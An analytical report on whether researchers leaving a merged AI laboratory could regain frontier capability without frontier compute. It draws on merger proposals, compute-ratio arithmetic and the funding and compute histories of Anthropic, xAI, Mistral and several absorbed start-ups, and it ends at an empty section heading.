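# Could departing AI researchers rebuild frontier capability without frontier compute?

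## What would departing researchers lack, and what counts as the frontier?

A small number of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2024 several writers have argued over whether these laboratories should merge into one organisation under government supervision, and in October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly described such a merger to his staff as one of three endgames for the industry. No merger has taken place, but if one did, some researchers would probably leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. In this report, "the consolidated entity" means the merged organisation, and "a departing group" means researchers who leave it, or one of today's laboratories, and go on working together. Such a group might again build models equal to the best, or it might have to settle for weaker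 ones and influence the field mainly through its ideas.

Departing researchers would keep their skills and their memory of what worked, but they would lose their employer's chips, trained models and code, along with the income that pays for the next generation of chips. How much these losses would matter depends a good deal on how the merger comes about, because some proposals would leave outsiders free to buy chips and others would not.

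### The proposals to merge the laboratories

The best-known forecast of a merger came in 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the United States government to be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any cognitive work a person can) by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories merging "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He presents this more as a prediction than a wish, though he plainly thinks the alternative is worse. He argues that private startups cannot keep their models from Chinese intelligence, that no chief executive should command what he considers a decisive weapon, and that laboratories racing one another cannot easily use part of their lead to make the technology safe. He does not think the government would have to nationalise the laboratories.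 It could form a joint venture with them and cloud providers, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing.

In his account, a core team of a few hundred researchers would work from a secure site under vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". The project would also gather every AI chip it could find. In that case, few people would leave, and those who did would find little hardware to use.

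In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought concludes that merging Western AGI projects is "probably net bad", though it stresses how unsure it is. Pooling Western chips would speed up the work and end the race between Western companies, but bureaucracy could slow the work again, and fewer projects might mean fewer new ideas. Forethought worries most about concentrated power, because without a competing project, fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A successful departing group would provide the competition that Forethought values, but people who want a merger in order to stop a race would want to prevent such a group from emerging.

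The most concrete plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would go much further towards stopping departing researchers from rebuilding frontier capability. The plan, a work in progress, is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium founded in 1964. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries would get access to its models and a share of its equity if they stopped such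 training too, and would lose all AI-related trade if they refused. A departing group would then have to find a country willing to accept those losses. Even a group with a leading laboratory's budget might manage training runs only a tenth the size of the project's.

Altman's remarks are evidence that the AI industry talks about merging, but not that any company is preparing to. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported them, and the journalist 龙玥, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, gives a fuller account in Chinese. Altman described three paths. He favours the first, an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He called the second the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who about ten years ago imagined an institution like the physics laboratory CERN that would in effect merge the main AI companies or pool what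 they produce. In the third, which Altman called obviously bad, a single company pulls ahead and takes away everyone else's computing power. He conceded that the first two paths need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI cannot at present give ground to its competitors.

Calls for public ownership are more common, but they mostly concern who should own the companies and whether to compensate shareholders. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, and by June 2026 President Trump was also considering partial ownership, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and his follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), insisted that the owners should get nothing for their shares. A state could do any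 of this while keeping the laboratories separate and leaving their researchers as free to resign as before.

Adam Thierer argued against all such schemes in June, before the autumn's calls, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes and profit-sharing). He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try them and fail, and that officials would end this process by picking the firms and the technical approaches. If he is right, a departing group might have an opportunity despite its lack of chips, because it could pursue ideas the consolidated entity had declined to try. But his argument is about innovation in general and doesn't cover how many chips it takes to turn a neglected idea into a leading model.

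The arrangements made so far are much looser. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to control the risks of its own models, check those controls internally, bring in outside evaluators and have a board committee read the results. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal regime. Two months later, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement", and the laboratories were publishing separate proposals. 龙玥 reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up a joint standards body to support independent evaluators inside each developer. The companies would keep their own chips, models and staff.

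### Compute and its uses

Compute is the processing that AI chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The word can also mean the chips themselves. Frontier compute is the amount available to the developers of the best models at a given time. The compute ratio, r, is the leader's compute divided by the departing group's, so a group with a tenth of the leader's compute has r = 10.

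Developers use compute for the final training run that produces a model, for experiments to decide how to carry out that run, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. A departing group could use less compute for inference at first because it has no users, but it would also lack the money that users bring in for chips. Experiment compute is harder to do without. Researchers usually have to test an idea for a better training method on smaller models, often many times, before anyone will risk a large run on it.

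Public evidence on the split is poor. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, cites an estimate that frontier developers spend less than 40 per cent of their computing power on inference. The column doesn't identify who made the estimate, and it argues for raising the share to 75 per cent. If the estimate is roughly right, frontier developers use more than half of their computing power for training and experiments, and comparing only final training runs would miss much of what the departing group lacks.

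Chips are only part of the story, because methods improve. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability: a model that took 100 units of compute last year might take 50 this year. (Estimates of the real rate vary.) Effective compute puts hardware and methods together:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of the algorithms

The leading laboratories use effective compute in their safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that OpenAI had committed to new safety tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it rose fourfold and Google DeepMind each time it rose sixfold. She considers effective compute a better guide to capability than the compute used in the main training run alone.

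By this definition, the leader's advantage in effective compute equals r multiplied by its advantage in algorithms. If the departing researchers remember everything that matters, the algorithmic advantage is close to 1 on the day they leave, and the gap is about r. This is the best case, and it may not hold. Some discoveries are scale-dependent improvements, meaning methods whose advantage grows with training compute, so they help a group with fewer chips less. The leader's algorithmic advantage can also grow later if its larger experiment budget lets it find better methods sooner.

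### How large frontier compute is

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about any model they planned to train with more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second, an illustrative figure, would need about 3,200 years to do 10^26. A thousand such chips would need a little over three years, ten thousand about four months, and a hundred thousand less than two weeks. Real clusters don't use all of their capacity, so these times are optimistic.

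If the forecasts hold, the largest runs are heading well beyond that. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a forecast that by 2030, even with limits on energy, data and chip manufacturing, developers will be able to train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That is an average increase of nearly fourfold a year over seven years. Situational Awareness forecasts that models will come out of clusters worth more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, and Forethought, extrapolating the trend in January 2026, puts the cost of the largest single training run at $1 trillion by the end of the decade. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because a cluster lasts longer than any one run, and both are forecasts, not records of spending. They still give a rough idea of how much money a departing group would need to match the frontier, and how fast that amount might grow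 while the group was still raising it.

### Three conditions of access

The value of r depends on what the departing group can legally and practically obtain, and three conditions cover most of the possibilities.

Under open purchase, the group may buy or rent any compute it can pay for. This condition holds now and would still hold if the government merged the companies and did nothing more. Every group that has broken away so far has worked under it, so their records are much better evidence about this condition than about the others. Money is the constraint. Investors have been willing to give large sums to what the press calls neolabs, research-first AI companies that raise money before they have a product and are usually founded by people from a leading laboratory. New safety rules could add to the cost of entry. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science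 and technology council, complained that Anthropic's latest proposals impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and smaller developers cannot.

A legal limit would cap the compute the group may use. The clearest proposal of this kind is Forethought's ban on frontier training outside the project. Biden's 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP but did not prohibit them. A lawmaker could write a cap using a similar threshold. The effect would depend heavily on the drafting, because a cap on each training run would still allow any number of smaller experiments, whereas a cap on total chips would restrict those too. If the cap stays fixed while the leader's training runs grow, r rises every year.

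In the small-hardware case, the group has perhaps a few hundred chips or fewer. This could happen because it lacks money, works in secret, or faces a government that takes the supply for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government project could use the Defense Production Act to absorb so much computing power that frontier training elsewhere became impossible in practice, without a formal ban. Under this American law, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can direct the distribution of scarce materials and services. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this use, especially without approval from Congress and the courts. A hundred of the illustrative chips described above would take 32 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A group in that position would more likely start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, or use distillation,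 training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### A frontier that moves

Frontier capability means matching the best model in existence at the time on a broad set of tasks. A group that matches the leader in mathematics but trails it everywhere else has not reached the frontier. The standard also rises while the group is working towards it.

Suppose a departing group starts with r = 10 and equal algorithms. Over the next year, both sides double the efficiency of their methods. The leader's compute grows fourfold, about the pace of the forecast for 2030, while the group's compute stays the same. The group's effective compute has doubled, so it can build a clearly better model than it could a year earlier, but the leader's has grown eightfold. The gap in effective compute has widened from tenfold to fortyfold. A small company's newest model can therefore beat last year's best even as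 the company falls behind. A more telling measure is the lag, the time a group takes to reach a level of capability after the best model has reached it.

"In existence" raises a different problem, because the best model may be one that only its developer can use. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, according to reporting reprinted by Ya Libnan. Anthropic has also said that unreleased versions of Claude found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. If the best model is unreleased, outsiders who compare a departing group with the best released model will underestimate how far behind the group is, and they can't measure by how much.

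The leader may also slow down on purpose. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next, and said Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by six weeks. A departing group outside such a rule could use the pause to catch up. Forethought wants its international project to be able to stop for months at a time during the most dangerous stretch of development, and it proposes the larger training runs partly so that the project would be far enough ahead to do so.

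## How did Anthropic and xAI reach the frontier, and with what compute?

Since 2020, Anthropic and xAI have both built models that matched the best on the market. Seven people from OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk founded xAI with a team of researchers mostly from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic took a little over three years to catch up, and xAI took about two. Both used a lot of compute, although Anthropic spent much less money before it caught up.

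### Anthropic before Claude 3

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in December 2020, after disagreements with its leadership over how to build AI, and launched their own company four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei had run the safety team and a team studying scaling laws, which describe how models improve when trained with more data and compute. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the scaling-laws research. Tom Brown, one of OpenAI's first 20 employees, was the lead author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time.

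In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, Brown and Amodei among them, measured how a model's loss (roughly, its average error in predicting the next piece of text) falls as training compute, C, rises:

loss ∝ C^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with a fairly precise idea of what to expect from a bigger model, but that knowledge was useful mainly to people who could raise the money for chips.

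Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 from investors including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, added tens of millions of dollars. In December, a year after leaving OpenAI, the group published research on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. That was less than a third of the 175 billion in GPT-3, which its members had worked on there.

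Anthropic's 2022 funding round raised $580 million, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in return for non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November, and its administrators later sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers. Anthropic kept the original money. Without FTX's investment, it would have had about $200 million for its first two years. Anthropic finished a first version of Claude in 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it.

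Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly the stronger model. By then Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic and become a cloud supplier to the company. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained that spring, Anthropic said it wanted to train a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It estimated that this would take on the order of 10^25 FLOP and expected to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months. It also told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up.

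Most of the money for this came from companies that sell compute. Venture investors added $450 million in May. In September Amazon promised up to $4 billion, with $1.25 billion paid immediately, and became Anthropic's main cloud provider. In October Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, with $500 million up front. By the end of 2023, Anthropic had received roughly $3.2 billion from investors.

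Claude 3 Opus followed in March 2024, about 38 months after the departure, and took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one scale. That ranking slightly overstates Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI, which had finished training the original GPT-4 in August 2022. OpenAI's researchers had had 19 months to work on successors, and they released one, GPT-4o, two months after Opus. Outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI had running internally in March 2024. Anthropic kept up afterwards, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes the two companies as "neck-and-neck competitors" ever since Claude's launch.

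By then, Anthropic more or less had frontier compute for the final training run. Epoch's rough estimates are about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 1.6×10^25 for Opus, which makes r about 1.3. In total compute, Anthropic was much further behind. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, citing the company's share-sale documents, reports 2024 revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion, so Anthropic's total costs, including compute, were about $3.4 billion. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute alone that year. If both companies paid similar prices, r was at least 2. If compute also took the same share of Anthropic's costs in 2024 as it did in 2025, r was between 3 and 4.

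Anthropic reached the frontier with a frontier-sized training run, but well before it had a frontier-sized stock of chips. It overcame a three- to fourfold disadvantage in compute, which is substantial but much smaller than the one most departing groups would face today.

### What Anthropic has bought since

Companies must publish their accounts before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended twice in November, disclosed its spending. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. It spent about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

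| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | less than $3.4 billion (all costs) |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $7.3 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | about $1.3 billion | about $18.8 billion |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026. That is about three times all the money it had raised by the end of 2023, a few months before it released Opus.

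Most of this compute does not go to customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion and free users at most $640 million. The rest, at least $5.93 billion or about two-thirds, went to training, research and the staff's own use of Claude. That figure probably overstates spending on training and experiments a little, because it includes inference for employees' own work. The breakdown is better evidence than the newspaper column's unsourced estimate of the inference share, and it supports the same conclusion. At the early-2026 rate, a departing group that served no customers would still have to compete with about $12 billion a year of research computing at Anthropic alone.

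The company's commitments are far larger than its spending, and the published totals need some untangling. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries the Reuters account, gives the parts:

- $161.2 billion in Broadcom equipment leases
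- $111.1 billion to Google
- $110 billion to Amazon
- $31.4 billion to Microsoft
- up to $84.5 billion to xAI
- about $20 billion for hardware from the chipmaker AMD

Anthropic cannot cancel about 80 per cent of this, or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

By 2 November the public total had reached $895.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and by 10 November it was $900.9 billion. The later total covers more deals than the one six weeks before, and some of its payments run as late as 2045, so the $380 billion difference does not mean the plan grew by that much. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half falls due by 2030, and mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without fixed dollar amounts. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September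 2027 is probably the most useful figure for judging what frontier compute costs now. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic is spending a little under $40 billion a year.

Investors paid for the early part of this expansion, and customers increasingly pay for the rest. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, including $15 billion from cloud providers, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation*. Its share sale in November, including a private placement with business partners, brought the company and its selling founders more than $107 billion. At the end of June, before that sale, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. So in five and a half years it had used about $9.4 billion of outside money,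 on top of what customers had paid.

That figure makes reaching the frontier look cheaper than it was, because other companies also borrow on Anthropic's behalf. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes one arrangement in which a special-purpose company raises debt, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion. Lenders would be unlikely to do this for a company without Anthropic's revenue.

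By the end of 2023, Anthropic had raised only about 2 per cent of the capital it would raise by June 2026. Investors first backed a team with a strong record, then a series of good models, and the largest sums came after Anthropic had matched OpenAI. A departing group would have to persuade investors with a record but no model, while the leaders spend more in a quarter than Anthropic raised in its first three years.

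Anthropic does not think its methods have removed its need for large amounts of compute. It told investors that without enough compute it may be unable to train competitive models, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists this among the main risks. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose even unlikely risks, and Anthropic also had hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts to justify. But it signed those contracts, most of which bind it for years, before it wrote the warning, which suggests it already believed it needed the compute.

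### xAI and Colossus

Musk registered xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July with eleven co-founders. Most had worked at DeepMind, Google or OpenAI, and others came from Microsoft, the University of Toronto and Tesla. They had not worked together as one team, so xAI resembles a departing group less closely than Anthropic does. But its founders brought similar knowledge, and unlike Anthropic at the start, xAI had a backer who could pay for a frontier-sized cluster almost at once.

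xAI's first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023. The company claimed that only models trained with much more data and compute, such as GPT-4, did better. Musk said xAI rented 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips from Oracle for Grok-2, which was released in August 2024. Epoch estimates that Grok-2 took about as much training compute as GPT-4, or somewhat more. It came close to matching the best models of that summer.

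By then xAI was building its own cluster, Colossus, in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The company says it installed 100,000 H100s in 122 days and later doubled the number. Training began there in July 2024. xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus with about ten times the compute used for Grok-2 and released it in February 2025, 23 months after the company was founded. An early version debuted at the top of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one.

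Epoch estimates that Grok 3 took roughly 4×10^26 FLOP to train, about twenty times its estimate for GPT-4. If an H100 sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, somewhat under half of its peak, 100,000 of them do about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day and would finish the run in about four months. The estimate is plausible because that fits between the start of training on Colossus and Grok 3's release.

Grok 3 matched the best released models of early 2025, but probably not the best in existence. OpenAI had shown a stronger reasoning model, o3, two months earlier but did not release it until April. Chatbot Arena votes also record which answers people prefer, a narrower measure than performance on a broad set of tasks. Even by a strict standard, xAI had gone in two years from nothing to within months of the leader.

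xAI caught up by buying as much compute as the leaders, and then more. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, about four times what Anthropic had raised by the time it caught up. xAI also got help from Musk's other companies, which few departing researchers could arrange. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send xAI and his social network X thousands of chips reserved for Tesla.

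Half of xAI's twelve founders, counting Musk, had left by February 2026, when his company SpaceX bought xAI. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, Christian Szegedy left in February 2025 and Igor Babuschkin left that August. The departing founders had experience training a frontier model but no longer had a claim on the cluster that trained it.

Anthropic now rents capacity at the original Colossus cluster. Your AI Reference (2026), an unsigned website that relays CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for it until May 2029. The arrangement has since grown. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's deals with the merged company, SpaceXAI, at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers everything. Anthropic has described itself as short of compute throughout its history, and SpaceXAI evidently decided that it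 would earn more from some of its chips by renting them to Anthropic than by using them itself. This is weak evidence that chips alone don't keep a company at the frontier, although SpaceX may simply have wanted the income before its listing.

### Did know-how stand in for chips?

Another possible explanation for Anthropic's rise is that its founders' skill let them get more out of each chip than anyone else, in which case a talented enough departing group could do the same. The best evidence for this is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, seven days after Grok 3. The two models scored in broadly the same range on general tests, and Claude was ahead in much practical coding. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that the model had used less than 10^26 FLOP and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Epoch's figure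 for Grok 3 is right, Anthropic matched it with at most a quarter of the compute. Using Epoch's estimate for Claude as well, the fraction was nearer a tenth.

Claude 3 Opus is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Epoch estimates that Google used about 5×10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, which it announced a few months before Opus came out. That is around three times the estimate for Opus, yet Opus did better on most of the tests for which both companies published scores.

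These ratios are weak evidence that Anthropic was more efficient than other developers. When a developer publishes nothing about a training run, Epoch has sometimes estimated the compute from the model's test scores. This method assumes that the developer was about as efficient as everyone else, so it cannot show that Anthropic was more efficient. Anthropic's own statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoids this problem, but it covers only the final run. It leaves out the experiments that led to the recipe and any larger models whose outputs Anthropic may have used as training data. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, and a run costing a few tens of millions of dollars would have been less than 1 per cent of that.

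The scaling law also makes the tie less surprising. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 per cent, a model trained with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference on many tests with better data and better training after the main run. Compute still matters, because small reductions in loss can bring large gains on difficult tasks.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio mostly measures how many customers were competing for the same chips, because Anthropic had bought that capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and demand then rose faster than it had planned. The increase is therefore not good evidence of growing skill.

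If know-how really was worth a factor of somewhere between three and ten in the final run, it would give one company a large advantage over another. It would be worth much less to people leaving the consolidated entity, because most of their colleagues would stay behind and would know the same things. Anthropic could be more skilful than xAI because the two companies had different staff, but a departing group could not count on being more skilful than the organisation that had trained it.

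Even a lasting tenfold efficiency advantage would not close the gap for a group without much money. If a group spends $100 million a year on research compute and the leader spends about $12 billion, r is about 120, and a group ten times as efficient would still be twelvefold behind. Anthropic's gap with OpenAI in 2024 was perhaps fourfold, and Anthropic could afford a final run nearly as large as the leader's.

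### Suppliers a merger might take away

Anthropic and xAI could buy chips from anyone willing to sell, as could later entrants such as Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Anthropic's biggest compute suppliers, Amazon and Google, were also its biggest investors. By late 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Both also resell Claude and build competing models.

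A merger of the leading laboratories would probably include some of those suppliers, since Google and xAI are both frontier developers. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the compute deals named in Anthropic's first public filing at roughly $782 billion to $807 billion. About two-thirds of that is for chips that Google designed or for capacity at SpaceXAI. A departing group that tried to repeat Anthropic's path might have to rent its chips from the organisation it had just left.

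The remaining third still comes to about $260 billion, from Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Amazon in particular would have reasons to back a challenger. When it invested in Anthropic, it had no leading model of its own and wanted customers for the chips it designs. So if only the laboratories merged, a well-funded group could still get compute from these companies. In Aschenbrenner's version, the cloud providers join the government's project too, which would leave the group with very little compute to buy.

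Long lead times would also put the group at a disadvantage. Anthropic ordered capacity more than a year ahead, and it also spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments between July and September 2026. It told investors that short-term compute currently costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A new group, with no long contracts, would start at the higher price.

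Neither Anthropic nor xAI went without frontier compute for long, so their histories don't show what researchers can do without it. The closest test is Anthropic's early period, when the people behind GPT-3 and the scaling laws had a few hundred million dollars and no large cluster. The Claude model they launched in March 2023 was good but well behind GPT-4.

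## What became of Mistral and the later breakaway labs?

Among the groups that have left large laboratories since Anthropic's founders did, only xAI has released a model that matched the best of its day on a broad set of tasks. Dozens have made some attempt, and several had more money in their first year than Anthropic had in its first. Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023, has the longest record among them. It has trained its own models throughout, with far fewer chips than the leading labs.

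### Mistral

Mistral's founders were Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta's AI research group, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. Lample and Lacroix had helped build Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The three raised €105 million within two months of founding the company and another €385 million that December, three or four times what Anthropic raised in its first year.

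Mistral's early models were small and very good for their size. In February 2024 the company released a bigger one, Mistral Large, which it ranked second only to GPT-4 among models available to outside developers through an API. Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that it had cost less than €20 million to train. At $2 an hour for an H100, a low price at the time, €20 million would buy about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, assuming each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second. The final training run therefore used at most about as much compute as Epoch estimates for Claude 3 Opus, a clearly better model released a week later.

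Mistral then stayed at roughly that scale while the leading labs moved to larger training runs. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), the company trained Mistral Large 3, its main model of December 2025, from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so three months on that cluster would give about 10^25 FLOP. That is a fortieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI had released ten months earlier. Mistral's cluster would have needed more than ten years to repeat xAI's run. The three months are a guess, but no plausible length of training would close the gap.

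Large 3 was a good open model, but no more than that. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3* reported that users' votes on LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena) placed it second among open models that answer without a long stage of reasoning, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released an improved model the day before. Mistral had already changed which models it compared itself with. In early 2024 it compared itself with GPT-4. By May 2025, as the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) recorded, it was boasting that its medium-sized model was "resoundingly better" than Meta's open model, Llama 4 Maverick.

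Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, has about a trillion parameters, with around 50 billion active at each step, and was trained on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026). The article describes the company's previous few models as unconvincing. If the chips belong to Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation and each does about 10^15 operations a second in practice, three months of training would use about 3×10^25 FLOP, perhaps 1.5 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022.

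Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, while it was still training the model. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gives the early results. On a test of software engineering, Large 4 scored below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3. It did better in narrower fields, scoring three times as high as Astra on a benchmark of legal work and locating objects in satellite images more accurately. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, gave the preview 38, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at the end of September. The two scores are probably comparable, because the firm had last revised its index on 7 September, before it scored either model.

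Mistral then released the weights on 29 October, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, under a licence that requires a separate agreement with Mistral to sell the model as a service. Mistral says the finished model scores higher on the index than any other Western open-weight model. Chinese open models are still ahead of it. Large 4 falls well short of the report's definition of frontier capability, even if it wins on some professional tasks.

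Mistral has since begun to buy compute on a larger scale. It raised €600 million in June 2024 and €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in September 2025, according to Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure*. A year later it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, as it announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* reports that it also borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of capacity, and that it wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. These are large sums for a European start-up, but the €3 billion is about what Anthropic spent on compute each month between July and September 2026.

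Mistral is better evidence than Anthropic of what a capable group can achieve with modest compute over several years, because Anthropic has since obtained much more. Mistral is less useful as a stand-in for people leaving a consolidated entity. Its founders came from Meta and DeepMind, neither of which had a language model as good as GPT-4 in April 2023, so they cannot have taken the recipe for one with them.

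### Three laboratories that larger companies absorbed

Between March and August 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders and many or most of the researchers of a young AI company, and paid to license its technology instead of buying the company.

Inflection had the most compute of the three. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with the DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. By mid-2023 it had raised about $1.5 billion and was assembling a cluster of 22,000 H100s. Suleyman talked of training models ten times larger than GPT-4 and then a hundred times larger. On 7 March 2024 the company announced Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. Twelve days later Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff joined Microsoft. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had users but very little revenue,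 not enough to pay for a model a hundred times larger than GPT-4.

Adept's founders were more direct about money. David Luan, formerly of OpenAI and Google, and his colleagues had raised about $415 million to build software agents on top of models they trained themselves. When Amazon hired Luan and much of his team in June 2024, Adept said that continuing to build both agents and models would have required devoting a lot of its attention to raising money for the models. It kept the agents and stopped trying to train its own large models.

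Character.AI gave a different reason for relying less on its own models. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer (the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models), left Google in 2021 with Daniel De Freitas to found the company. They raised roughly $190 million and trained their own models for a very popular chatbot. In August 2024 both returned to Google with part of the research team. Character.AI's announcement said that it had to train everything itself when it began, but many good pre-trained models had since become available, so it would now rely more on other people's. This reason is partly about compute, since a company that can use other people's models doesn't need the chips to train a first-rate one itself.

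These explanations come from press announcements written to reassure customers and regulators, and each company also had a buyer offering a lot of money. Even so, all three companies still had researchers who could train models, and Inflection's last model was close to the best. They lacked the income to pay for the next model, and the firms that absorbed them had it. Shazeer left Google again in the summer of 2026 and joined OpenAI instead of starting another laboratory.

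### The laboratories founded since 2024

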